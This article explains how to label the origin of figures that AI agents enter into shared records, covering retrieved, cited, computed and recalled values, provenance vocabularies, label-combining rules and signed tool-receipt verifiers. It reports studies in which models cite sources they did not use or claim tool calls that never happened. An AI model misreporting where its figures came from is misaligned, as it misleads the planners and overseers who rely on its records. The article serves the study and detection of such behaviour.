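# Labelling the origin of figures in shared records: retrieved, cited or recalled by an AI model

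## What a provenance label on a figure records

A provenance label is a mark on a single number or value that records how the writer obtained it. Footnotes in scholarly papers and source notes under statistical tables have long recorded this. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, have made the origin of a number harder to record because they can look it up, copy it from a document, or produce it from their training without consulting anything, and the digits look the same in each case.

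Many AI models now work as agents that plan a task, call software tools and write down the results with little supervision. The results often go into a shared record, meaning a database, table, wiki, report or agent memory that several people or AI agents write to and read from. Later readers usually have only the digits to judge a figure by.

### One entry, four possible histories

Suppose a regional health authority keeps a shared table of towns, which its planners use to decide where to open clinics. An AI agent fills in one row with "population 48,210".

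The number 48,210 is a *retrieved value* if the agent queried the national statistics office's database, the database returned that number, and the software logged both the query and the reply. It is a *cited value* if the agent copied it from a document and gave the location, such as page 14 of a PDF from the town council. It is a *recalled value* if the agent consulted no source for the task and the model produced the number from its training. It is a *computed value* if the agent got it by multiplying 19,284 households by an average household size of 2.5.

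| Origin of 48,210 | What a reader can check | What may be wrong | What a careful reader does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from the statistics office | The logged query and reply | An old estimate, or the surrounding district instead of the town | Runs the query again for the latest year and compares the area code |
| Cited from the council PDF | Page 14 | A misread digit or column, or a mistake in the PDF itself | Opens the page, then looks for the council's own source |
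| Recalled from training | Nothing behind the entry, only outside sources | Invention, an earlier census, another town's number | Looks the number up before using it |
| Computed from households | Both inputs and the multiplication | A household count from another year, or a national average in place of the local one | Traces each input to its own origin and repeats the calculation |

The computed entry is the most complicated of these, because its inputs can have different origins. The agent may have retrieved the household count but recalled the 2.5. If 2.5 is the national average and the town's own average is 2.3, the multiplication is correct but the estimate is too high and should be about 44,350. The method also leaves out people in care homes, barracks and student halls, who don't live in ordinary households. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that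 read US company filings, stores a computed number as a formula over logged inputs, each with its location in a document, so that a checker can redo the calculation.

### How a model produces a number without a source

Developers train a language model by having it predict text and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions improve. The trained model uses these weights to compute which words or digits are likely to follow a given question, without looking anything up in stored documents. A database query about an unknown town returns no result. Text generation has no built-in check for a missing record, so a model can follow "the population of the town is" with a plausible five-digit number whether or not the true one left any usable trace in training. A model can decline to answer only if training has taught it to.

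In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. A model can learn spelling from patterns across many examples, but it can't infer a person's birthday that way and must have seen the date in training. From this the paper derives a lower bound on errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A small town's population is a similar kind of fact.

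Their second explanation is that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to the tests end up with models that guess. Some developers have since moved away from this. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that deducts points for wrong answers, the highest accuracy is 68%. The model Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right, and declined or partly answered the rest. The next-lowest rates are 11% and 14%. Some current models may therefore leave a population cell blank, but others are still more likely to guess.

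How well a model recalls something depends heavily on how often the subject came up in training. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than fifty. The quality of the references rose along an S-shaped curve with the size of the model and the amount of literature on the topic. These two factors accounted for 60% of the variation in the main analysis of 16 models. The same curve may not hold for population figures, but a model is still likely to recall them less well for a town that few documents mention.

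Models seem to be particularly weak on official statistics. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked eight models the same demographic and health questions about Britain, the United States and Nigeria. The three strongest models answered 66–79% correctly for Britain and the United States, but none of the eight exceeded 31% for Nigeria in any language. On a wider set of questions covering all 54 African countries, the best model scored 96% on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. They also cite LocalBench, a test about US counties, on which models scored up to 56.8% on narrative questions but under 15.5% on numerical ones. An accurate paragraph about a town's history is therefore poor evidence that the same model has the town's population right.

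When a model recalls a wrong number, it is often a real number for another place or year. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested two models, without tools, on three income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, in every state and the District of Columbia. Both models were right in roughly half to two-thirds of their answers about pregnant women and infants, and in 21–28% of those about parents. For parents in Oklahoma, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 41% of the federal poverty level, which was Oklahoma's standard in 2018. One of its Indiana answers matched Kentucky's current limit but no Indiana value from 2018 to 2025. Other errors came from a different reporting convention or matched nothing Feng had on file. A recalled 48,210 could likewise be the town's population in an earlier census or the population of another town with the same name.

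Asking the model a second time is a limited check, because it may repeat the same wrong value. In Feng's test, GPT-5.6 Sol did this for 62 of 153 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 51. Numbers that change between attempts are a reason for suspicion. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained models on false posts about bushfires, and the models then asserted that police had arrested arsonists, but the number of arrests changed from answer to answer.

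### What search, tools and documents change

When a model has a database tool, it writes a request, the surrounding software (the runtime) executes it, and the reply goes into the prompt, the text from which the model writes its answer. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) builds on this division of labour. Since the runtime makes the call, it can also keep a signed log entry, or receipt, of what it sent and what came back, and the model cannot forge the signature. In document search, software similarly finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

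Even when a number is in the prompt, the model still generates the digits one piece at a time, and both the prompt and the weights affect the result. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) measures the influence of each by giving models a false statement, such as a wrong capital for a country, and then asking for the fact. When the researchers replaced the bare statement with a fluent passage making the same false claim, the probability that a model would follow the text rose in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19 (range 0.01 to 0.57). A number in the prompt therefore strongly influences the answer but does not guarantee it, and the wording around the number also matters.

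*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same fifteen models from memory, with a search tool, and with a document in the prompt. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% from memory, 73.2% with search and 62.1% with a document. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4%, 83.8% and 69.0%. The three tests use different questions, and for the memory and search tests the researchers dropped questions that certain models had answered correctly without searching, so the gaps do not measure the benefit of a tool. The models are also a year old. Still, the results are evidence against reading "the model had access to the source" as "the model got the number from the source, correctly", because no model scored above 74.2% with a document in the prompt.

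### Truth, confidence, agreement and the AI notice

The labels "retrieved" and "recalled" don't establish whether a figure is correct. Feng's models recalled many limits correctly. A figure can also appear in the source and still be the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues report a question about how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. The model GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is in the official filing but is the holding of a single firm in the group. The group as a whole held 2,854,645. Zhu and colleagues use *binding* to mean what a number refers to, including its entity, concept, period, unit and scope. They check separately whether the digits are right, whether the binding is right, and whether the cited source backs the claim. A receipt for the town's entry would prove that the statistics office returned 48,210, but the label "retrieved"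 doesn't show whether the agent had asked about the town or the district of the same name.

An agent's confidence in a figure is separate from the figure's origin. An agent may be sure of a page it misread, or hesitant about a number it recalled correctly. *PatchLens* (2026), a study of how to explain the workings of language models to non-experts, uses the sentence "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" as a quiz item. A model that writes this sentence generates the "99%" by the same process as the rest. Writing "high confidence" beside 48,210 therefore adds a second generated statement, and the reader still doesn't know where to check the number.

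Agreement with a source is the hardest of the four to separate from origin, because a citation seems to record both. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have recalled the answer from training and then picked a document that fitted. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases. A citation is *supporting* if the passage agrees with the claim, and *faithful* if the passage also influenced the claim. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test for that influence by changing the number in the document and asking again. If someone edits page 14 of the council PDF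 to read 51,900 and the agent still enters 48,210 with a citation to page 14, the number came from memory. Abbas and colleagues found that models attach citations to recalled values about as readily as to values they have read, though the share of citations attached to recalled values differs between models.

If page 14 does contain 48,210, this matters little to a reader who opens the page, since the council's number is evidence however the agent got its own. But an agent that starts from a remembered number and searches for a match can settle on an old PDF that agrees and pass over a newer one that does not. A reader who never opens the page is worse off, because they may assume from the citation that someone took the number from the document. Two entries that cite different documents may also look like independent confirmation when both numbers came from one model's memory.

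A general "made with AI" notice would not show which of the four histories a figure has, because the agent wrote the entry in all four. The notice may also be missing from a recalled figure, for example when an employee types in a number from a chatbot's reply.

### Who writes the label

A label is an entry that a person or a program has to produce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, sort such records by how they are produced. The runtime can write them as events happen, a person or another model can infer them afterwards, or the agent can declare them. The survey ranks the agent's declarations as the weakest kind. In the town's example, the three would be a log of the query, an auditor's later finding that the agent must have used the PDF, and the word "retrieved" written by the agent. Self-labelling takes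 the least effort, but it has an obvious weakness because the model generates the word by the same process as the digits.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish derivation from support. A record that one value derives from another establishes its lineage, the chain of earlier entries and sources behind it, but does not show that any step was correct. Formal vocabularies exist for recording lineage, but using one does not ensure that an agent records it truthfully.

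A label on 48,210 helps the planners only if it is accurate, survives copying and prompts someone to act on it. An entry marked "retrieved" is accurately labelled if there is a query behind it. The label also has to stay with the number when a downstream agent (one that reads another agent's entry and acts on it or restates it) moves it into a briefing, rounds it to 48,000 or divides the number of hospital beds by it. Acting on the label could mean looking up a population marked "recalled" before choosing the site of a clinic. A false "retrieved" can leave the planners worse off than no label, because it removes their reason to check.

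## Label vocabularies and the rules for combining them

People must agree on what a label means before they can test whether it is accurate. Database researchers, web engineers, biologists, statisticians and makers of health-record software have created vocabularies for the origin of data, mostly before AI agents began to fill in tables. These vocabularies handle copied and computed figures fairly well, but none has a code for a figure that a model recalled.

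### Where a value came from and why it is there

The most exact definitions come from database research. *Why and Where* (Buneman et al., 2001) defines two kinds of provenance for a value in a query result. The value's "where" provenance is the location in the source database from which the query extracted it, and its "why" provenance is the source data that had some influence on its being in the result.

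*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference between where-provenance and why-provenance with a travel website's database. One table lists agencies with their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query for agencies that offer boat tours returns "BayTours, 415-1200". The where-provenance of the phone number is a single cell, in the phone column of the agency's row. The why-provenance of the result consists of two sets of rows, because BayTours runs two boat tours. One set contains the agency's row and the Santa Cruz tour, and the other contains the agency's row and the Monterey tour. Either set is enough to put BayTours in the result, and the paper calls such a set a witness.

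In the health authority's table, a retrieved 48,210 has a where-provenance, the cell in the statistics office's database. A computed 48,210 has none, because neither of its inputs, 19,284 households and an average size of 2.5, is the same number, but the two inputs together form a witness for it. The recalled 48,210 resembles a constant that the query itself writes into the result. Cheney and colleagues give such a value an empty provenance, meaning that the entry exists but nothing in the source data accounts for it. They use "undefined" for a row that is not in the result. A number that an employee typed in by hand would also have an empty provenance, so emptiness alone doesn't show that a model was involved.

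Where-provenance also depends on how someone wrote the query. The travel database has the agency's name in both tables, and two queries that always return the same rows can copy the name from different places. If the statistics office and the health ministry both publish the town's population, two agents could label the same 48,210 with different tables, even if the ministry copies its figure from the office. DBNotes, a system that Cheney and colleagues describe, has a setting that collects the locations from every equivalent form of the query, so the label no longer depends on which form the programmer chose.

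### The town's population in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a more general vocabulary in 2013. *PROV-DM* describes the history of data using entities (such as a document or a number), activities that use and produce them, and agents that bear some responsibility. An agent can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software. The central relation is derivation, which means transforming, updating or building on one entity to make another. *Quotation* is derivation by copying all or part of an entity. *Primary source* is derivation from something made by an agent with direct experience of the topic at the time.

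In PROV's notation, the four histories of 48,210 look like this. The prefix "ex:" marks names invented for the example.

```
// all four histories
entity(ex:pop, [ prov:value="48210" ])
agent(ex:bot, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
wasAttributedTo(ex:pop, ex:bot)

// retrieved
activity(ex:query)
entity(ex:reply, [ prov:type="database reply" ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:reply, ex:query, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:pop, ex:reply, [ prov:type='prov:Quotation' ])

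// cited
entity(ex:pdf, [ prov:type="council report", ex:page="14" ])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:pop, ex:pdf, [ prov:type='prov:Quotation' ])

// computed
entity(ex:households)
entity(ex:household-size)
activity(ex:multiply)
used(ex:multiply, ex:households, -)
used(ex:multiply, ex:household-size, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:pop, ex:multiply, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:pop, ex:households)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:pop, ex:household-size)

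// recalled
// (nothing to add)
```

The retrieved and cited values both count as quotations, and only the logged query distinguishes them. If the council took its number from the census, another line can name the census as the PDF's primary source. W3C made "primary source" a relation between two entities because the same document can be primary for one thing and not for another. The council's PDF, for example, is a primary source for the council's own spending but not for a census count. W3C also acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as primary. Software libraries offer shortcuts for these relations, such as "wasQuotedFrom" and "hadPrimarySource" in prov.

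The recalled value is harder to express. Most of PROV is optional, and W3C suggests using attribution alone when the activity behind an entity is unknown or irrelevant. A retrieved figure therefore looks the same as a recalled one if its writer left out the query. The writer could add a line deriving 48,210 from the model's weights, but the weights also contribute to digits the model copies from page 14, so the line would fit every figure the model writes. The remaining option is to invent a type such as "ex:Recalled". PROV permits this, but software written elsewhere won't be able to interpret the new type.

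### Codes for evidence in biology

Biologists have labelled single statements in a shared database for decades. The Gene Ontology is a collection of statements, called annotations, about what genes do, and each must have an evidence code. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six families. They include experimental codes such as IDA (inferred from direct assay), computational ones such as ISS (inferred from sequence or structural similarity), and codes for statements by authors and by curators, the specialists who read papers and enter annotations. A separate code, IEA, covers annotations that software generates and no curator reviews.

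The codes closest to "cited" are TAS, for a traceable author statement, and NAS, for a non-traceable one. A curator uses TAS when a paper cites a reference for a statement. NAS is for statements supported by neither results nor a reference, and the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Non-traceable Author Statement (NAS)* page extends it to database entries that don't cite a paper. "Traceable" here means that the source itself cites the original evidence. By analogy, the figure 48,210 would be TAS if it came from a council PDF that cites the census. It would be NAS if it came from a PDF that cites nothing, or from a database that gives no reference, even though anyone could repeat the database query.

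The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Traceable Author Statement (TAS)* page also warns that a cited experiment may concern a different organism from the one in the paper. This is a binding error, like mistaking a district's population for the town's. The page advises curators to find the original experiment and annotate from that if they have time, and to remove the TAS annotation once an experimental one is in place.

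Until July 2006, curators could use TAS for textbook knowledge, such as the fact that enolase is an enzyme of glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down sugar. At a meeting that year they concluded that such knowledge is not traceable to a source, and the TAS page now directs curators who rely on common knowledge to IC, "inferred by curator". IC is the nearest human equivalent of a label for recalled values, but the Gene Ontology Consortium's *With field* page requires an IC annotation to name another annotation as an input, so a remembered fact can't be the whole basis for an entry. For example, a curator may infer that a protein acts in the cell nucleus from an existing annotation that it is a certain kind of transcription factor, together with the common knowledge that such factors work there.

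Another useful code is ND, which Mouse Genome Informatics' *Gene Ontology Annotations* lists as "no biological data available". An agent could use an equivalent code in the towns table to record that it had looked for a population figure and found none, whereas a blank cell might only mean that nobody had looked.

The Evidence and Conclusion Ontology, a larger vocabulary to which the Gene Ontology codes are mapped, separates evidence from assertion method, which the codes mix. Its *About ECO* defines evidence as information that supports a statement, and the assertion method as the way someone or something attached the statement to its subject. Because of this distinction, the ontology's developers moved "inferred from electronic annotation" out of the evidence terms and renamed it "automatic assertion". For the town, page 14 is the evidence and "entered by an agent" is the assertion method.

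These lists include machine learning. The Evidence and Conclusion Ontology has a term for it, ECO:0008000, which the zebrafish database ZFIN lists as *machine learning method evidence*. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *GO REFs* include GO_REF:0000117, for annotations made by ARBA, a system of machine-learning models. But the ontology's term describes models that predict new labels from data about an entity. If someone also used it for a census figure that a language model recalled, readers couldn't tell whether the figure was predicted or recalled.

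### Statistics, Wikidata and health records

Official statistics use much shorter codes. In SDMX, the format in which statistical offices and central banks exchange data, a publisher can attach a one-letter observation status to each value: A for normal, E for estimated, F for forecast, I for imputed, P for provisional and U for low reliability. The letter describes the number's status at the office that publishes it. An agent that copies a provisional 48,210 should copy the P as well, but planners could not learn from any letter whether the agent had queried the office or recalled the number. Marking a recalled figure E would mislead readers of official statistics, who expect an estimate to have a method behind it.

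Wikidata, the open database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, attaches references to individual statements. An editor could enter 48,210 under "population" (P1082) and support it in several ways:

- A retrieved value would have "stated in" (P248) for the statistics office's database, "reference URL" (P854) for the address of the query, and "retrieved" (P813).
- A cited value would have "stated in" for the council's report and "page(s)" (P304) for page 14.
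- For a computed value, "inferred from" (P3452) can point to another Wikidata item and "based on heuristic" (P887) can name the rule.

The property called "retrieved" can mislead anyone matching vocabularies, because it holds the date someone consulted a source. Editors use it for both web documents and database queries. If a model recalled the figure 48,210, the figure would have no reference, like any other statement that an editor left unsourced.

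Of the cases here, only health records have a code that explicitly names artificial intelligence. FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7 for exchanging medical records, has a Provenance resource that draws on PROV and gives each source a role such as "quotation" or "revision". HL7's security labels also include a group for who asserted a piece of information: PATAST for a patient, CLINAST for a clinician, DEVAST for a device and AIAST for artificial intelligence. Like any general AI notice, AIAST would fit all four histories of 48,210, so it wouldn't show which one applies.

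| Vocabulary | Retrieved | Cited | Computed | Recalled by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database provenance | Source cell | Only if the document is in the database | Input rows | Empty, as for a number typed by hand |
| PROV | Quotation from a logged reply | Quotation from a document | Activity and its inputs | No code |
| Gene Ontology | NAS if a curator reviews it, IEA if not | TAS or NAS | IC or ISS, with inputs named | No code |
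| SDMX observation status | No code | No code | E or I in some cases, without the inputs | No code |
| Wikidata | P248 with P854 | P248 with P304 | P3452 or P887 | No code |
| HL7 FHIR | Source with a role | Source with a role | Several sources | No code, though AIAST marks AI authorship |

A team can easily add the missing code to its own table, and some systems built for AI agents, including Basu's receipts, define their own classes of claims. Getting other people's software to recognise the code is harder. A code also doesn't show who assigned it or whether anyone changed it afterwards. Wang and colleagues treat protection against later changes as a separate attribute, which they call trace assurance, and found that few of the systems they surveyed report any such protection.

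### One label per document, row or value

Suppose the health authority's table has 300 towns and 12 columns. Labelling the whole table takes one label, labelling each row takes 300, and labelling each value takes 3,600. A single label takes little effort, but if an agent recalled one population and retrieved everything else, that label would either cast doubt on 3,599 sound values or hide the doubtful one. Row labels would show planners which town had a recalled value, but not whether it was the population or the number of hospital beds. They would need a label on each value to identify the right cell.

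Cheney and colleagues distinguish an eager approach to provenance, in which the query carries annotations along with the data, from a lazy one, which works out the provenance when somebody asks for it. Eager recording slows the query and takes up storage, but the label remains usable after the source has disappeared. Lazy recording adds no work when the query runs, but it needs the original source, the output and the exact transformation between them. An auditor can analyse a database query later because it is a fixed transformation, whereas running a language model again may produce a different number. Even if the number is the same, the rerun doesn't show whether the model retrieved, cited or recalled it. There is therefore a strong case for recording the origin of a model's figures as it writes them.

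A single value may also need more than one label. The older wiki version of the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* lets curators enter the same annotation several times with different codes if a paper describes several methods that each support it. An agent that got 48,210 by querying the statistics office and also found it on page 14 could likewise enter the figure twice with different labels.

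### A budget per head from mixed inputs

Labels get harder to assign when an agent combines figures. Suppose it retrieves a town's annual budget of €96,420,000 from the finance ministry's database, recalls a population of 48,210, and divides one by the other. The result is €2,000 per head. If the true population is 51,900, the correct figure is about €1,858. "Computed" is an accurate label for the €2,000, but readers can't tell from it that the population was recalled.

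The traditional solution comes from computer security, where programmers track whether secret or untrustworthy data has affected a result. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rule, which gives the output of an operation the most restrictive label among its inputs. A function of one trusted and one untrusted argument gives an untrusted result. With "recalled" as the weakest label, the budget per head is therefore labelled "recalled". Software can apply the rule without analysing the calculation, and the rule never hides a weak input as long as the input labels are right.

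Its main weakness is that combining figures can weaken a label but never strengthen it. If 5% of the figures in a shared record are recalled, at random, and every later figure combines ten figures from the record, about 60% of the new figures will have no recalled input (0.95¹⁰). A figure that combines ten of these new figures, each built from different inputs, rests on a hundred original figures and has less than a 1% chance of avoiding the weak label. Older, unlabelled entries make this worse. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label, which is cautious, but in a record kept for years without labels, almost every calculation would then start out as weak. Security researchers call this gradual spread *label creep*. Once nearly every figure has the warning, it no longer helps planners choose which ones to check.

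Language models speed up the spread, because everything in the prompt can affect the answer. If an agent reads nine official pages and one forum post, a strict version of the rule marks its whole answer as untrusted, even if the answer doesn't use the post. An even stricter version would count the model's weights as an input, so every figure the model writes would be labelled as partly recalled, including one it copied correctly from a database.

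The weakest-input rule also needs an order from strong to weak, and people who work with evidence codes disagree about whether there is one. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Best Practices* state that "There is no hierarchy of evidence codes", and the older guide warns against treating the codes as a measure of quality. According to a document on the consortium's wiki, however, an annotation backed by an experiment is plainly better than any prediction. Both views have some merit for population figures. A recalled number is usually worse than a retrieved one, but it's not obvious whether a query to a database last updated in 2019 is better than a page in this year's council report. Siddiqui and colleagues allow for labels that differ in more than one respect, such as reliability and age. Under the weakest-input rule, combining a reliable figure from last month with an unreliable one from today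 gives "unreliable, last month", which describes neither input.

### Passing on only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a more permissive rule for language models, under which an answer takes only the labels of the documents that influenced it. One of their examples is a search for the population of New York City. A trusted result gives 8.4 million as of 2021, and an untrusted one gives around 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million. This answer would be labelled untrusted under the weakest-input rule, but it is labelled trusted under the permissive rule because the trusted result was enough to produce it.

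The procedure first runs the model on all the documents and keeps its answer. It then removes the documents with the weakest labels and measures how much the probability that the model gives to the same answer falls. The measure is *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the typical probability of each piece of text in the answer. For an answer of *n* pieces, the typical probability is the *n*th root of the product of their probabilities. If it is 0.80 with all the documents and 0.75 without the weakest-labelled ones, perplexity rises from 1.25 to about 1.33. An increase below a chosen tolerance, which was 0.2 in one of the experiments, means that the removed documents were not needed. The procedure then runs the model again on the remaining documents and returns the new answer with the better label. If the typical probability instead falls to 0.50, perplexity rises to 2 and the weaker label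 stays.

The researchers tested this on a small and a large version of Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. The first test used invented personal records spread over 14 documents, each with its own label, which gave about 16,000 possible combinations of labels. The procedure found exactly the right labels for 86% of the questions with each version. When the researchers instead asked the model which documents had influenced it, a form of self-labelling, the small version was right 2% of the time and the large version 13%.

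The news test was harder. It consisted of 3,465 questions about pairs of articles, one reliable and one not. The weakest-input rule was too strict for 647 of them. The permissive procedure corrected the label in 57% of these cases with the small model and 39% with the large one. But when it gave a better label, it had wrongly left out a label in 23% of cases with the small model and 19% with the large one. A more realistic search step, which sometimes failed to find the right article, raised these error rates to 30% and 26%.

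The third test is closest to an agent filling in a table. It used 40 manually written conversations in which a model searched the web, emails or a calendar, and the label could be improved in 20 of them. The procedure improved it in 85% of those 20 with the small model and 95% with the large one, compared with 45% and 80% for asking the model directly. These percentages are mainly of historical interest because there were only 20 cases and the models are now old. Still, removing documents and measuring the effect did much better than asking the model when there were many possible sources, and the gap was smaller when there were only two.

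The method depends on running the model a second time without the removed documents. Because the model no longer sees them, Siddiqui and colleagues can guarantee that those documents did not affect the final answer, even if the procedure misjudged their influence. A system that skipped the second run and put the improved label on the original answer would lose this guarantee. The new answer may also be worse. In the agent test, when the untrusted document was necessary, answers from the reduced set of documents matched the correct one much less closely.

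However, the guarantee covers documents but not the model's memory, which leaves a serious gap for provenance labels. Suppose an agent has the ministry's budget, which it retrieved, and a forum post that gives the population as 48,210. The model can also recall 48,210 from training. If the procedure removes the post, the model may still produce €2,000 with nearly the same probability, because it can supply the population itself. The procedure would then drop the post's weak label and mark the result "retrieved", although the population now comes from memory. This gap matters less for poisoned and confidential documents, which were the concern of Siddiqui and colleagues. A provenance system would need a separate test for recall, such as the changed-document test that Abbas and colleagues used.

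The permissive rule can go wrong in two further ways. Someone can add distracting, unreliable material that prevents the system from ever improving a label. A trusted source can also raise a claim's label by repeating it. Siddiqui and colleagues present this as useful, for example when a university's IT department confirms advice from an unknown website, but it could also hide the fact that a number was recalled. If the council copies 48,210 from the health authority's table into its next report, an agent that finds both will see that a trusted document gives the same number and drop the weaker label.

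### Keeping every input

The remaining option is to keep every label. The entry for €2,000 would then include the division, the budget labelled "retrieved" and the population labelled "recalled". The result of a division depends on both numbers, so the permissive rule removes nothing if it works correctly. The weakest-input rule keeps only "recalled" and discards information that a planner could use. Anyone who has the full set can still work out the weakest label from it.

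Gene Ontology already does a version of this. An IC or ISS annotation must name its inputs, and curator inferences that rest on at least one similarity inference have a separate reference, GO_REF:0000111, so readers can see that one uncertain step rests on another. The curators' wiki document also mentions a rule that a similarity inference must point to an entry backed by an experiment, though curators relaxed it for some organisms. A comparable rule for the towns table would forbid calculations based on recalled figures, or allow them only one step from a retrieved one.

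The full set can also be used to estimate how much uncertainty has built up. Trio, a database system that Cheney and colleagues describe, stores a probability with each row and a record of the rows it came from. In their example, two rows with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 combine into a result with a probability of 0.63, the product of the two, which is correct if their errors are independent. The weakest-input rule would have given 0.7, because it doesn't account for how many inputs are doubtful.

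The drawback is that these records can become large. Under the definitions Cheney and colleagues review, the lineage of a total or an average includes every row that went into it, so the average budget per head across 300 towns would have 600 inputs, each of which may have its own history. Researchers have looked for ways to compress or approximate such records. A table can also show the weakest label and keep the full set behind a link. The planner who opens the link for this town finds that only the population needs checking, looks it up, and changes €2,000 to €1,858 without retrieving the budget again.

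## Systems in which software assigns the label

Rules for combining labels are only useful if the original labels are right, and models are often wrong about which documents they relied on. Several systems therefore have software other than the model assign the label. The runtime sends each query and receives the reply, so it can record the origin of a figure such as 48,210 even if the model misreports it.

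These systems act at different points. Some log the query as it runs, some compare the number with the source just before it appears on screen, some insert the digits themselves, and others look for the source after the model has answered.

### A signed receipt for each query

In NabaOS, which Basu built, each receipt has an identifier, the tool's name, the time and duration of the call, the number of results, and key facts from the reply, such as names, prices or dates. It also has a *hash* of the request and another of the reply. A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. The last field is a signature, which the program computes from other fields and a secret key. The model gets the reply and the receipt's identifier but never the key.

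The signature seems to protect less than it should. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate it, but the formula in the paper covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Under that formula, someone with access to the log could change the population among the receipt's facts from 48,210 to 51,900 and the signature would still be valid. To find the change, an auditor would have to go back to the raw reply, whose hash the signature does cover.

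The secret key is also poorly suited to a shared record because it both creates and checks the signatures, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) instead signs receipts with a private key and lets any reader check them with a public key. The signing program runs separately from the agent and removes the private key from the settings it passes to each tool, so a compromised tool can't sign receipts.

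### Six classes of claim

A receipt shows that a query took place, but software still has to link the receipt to a sentence in the agent's answer. Basu sorts claims into six classes, each with its own check, based on the theory of the sources of knowledge from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy.

| Class | Example for the town | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "The population is 48,210" | The number matches the facts in the receipt |
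| Inference | "The town needs a second clinic" | The facts behind the inference are in a receipt |
| Comparison | "It is about as large as the next town" | The comparison is valid |
| External source | "The council's website gives 48,210" | The agent fetched that website |
| Absence | "The office has no figure for this year" | The query returned no results |
| Ungrounded | "The population is 48,210", with no receipt | Nothing, so the software flags the claim |

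Retrieved values belong to the first class, cited values to the fourth and recalled values to the last. Computed values have no class of their own and would probably count as inferences. For inferences, the software confirms that the inputs exist but doesn't redo the arithmetic.

When a user asks a question, the runtime queries the tool and signs a receipt, then gives the model the reply, the receipt's identifier and an instruction to classify its own claims. The model writes its answer, then lists the class and receipt for each claim. The software looks up each receipt, checks its signature and compares it with the claim. The user then sees the answer with a trust level, ranging from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

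The fourth step is self-labelling, so the system still needs the model's cooperation. Claude models supplied the list in about 92% of answers, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. These figures don't measure how often the models chose the right class. If the list is missing, the software treats the whole answer as ungrounded, though it can still detect some errors, such as a count that differs from the receipt.

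### How many errors the receipts catch

Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic cases in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. A third had no errors, and each of the others had one of six kinds of error that Basu had inserted, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". The software caught:

- 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened
- 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing
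- 89.1% of wrong facts, such as a changed name or price
- 87.6% of wrong counts
- 82.3% of inferences presented as facts from a tool
- 78.4% of citations to web pages that the agent never fetched

It also raised a false alarm in 4% of the correct cases. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers caught 45% of the errors and raised false alarms in 12% of the correct cases.

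The paper's overall detection rate is 91%, which is inconsistent with the six rates above. Each kind of error appears 200 times, so the overall rate should be the average of those six rates, about 87%. The rates for the four languages do average 91%, but they cover the same 1,200 errors, so at least one set of results must be wrong. The difference is too small to change the comparison with asking twice.

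A bigger concern is that the inserted errors are the kind the method is suited to catch. A receipt has a field for the number of results, and one kind of inserted error changes that number. Errors by real agents may be harder to match to a field. Maxwell's program, which checked claims about actions, such as having sent an email, rather than figures, did worse in live use. It judged 93% of cases correctly on a fixed benchmark of 250, but only 77% on 60 live runs. In the live runs it caught 25 of the 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 true ones. If a third of the true figures in the towns table had warnings, planners would soon ignore the warnings.

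Basu also checked how often claims at each trust level were correct. Claims marked "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time and those marked "unreliable" 23.4% of the time. Ungrounded claims, which rested on the model's memory, were correct 71.2% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues found much lower accuracy on Nigerian statistics, so the 71.2% figure does not hold for every recalled value, and a recalled population for a small Nigerian town deserves less trust.

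### Preventing swaps and unsigned entries

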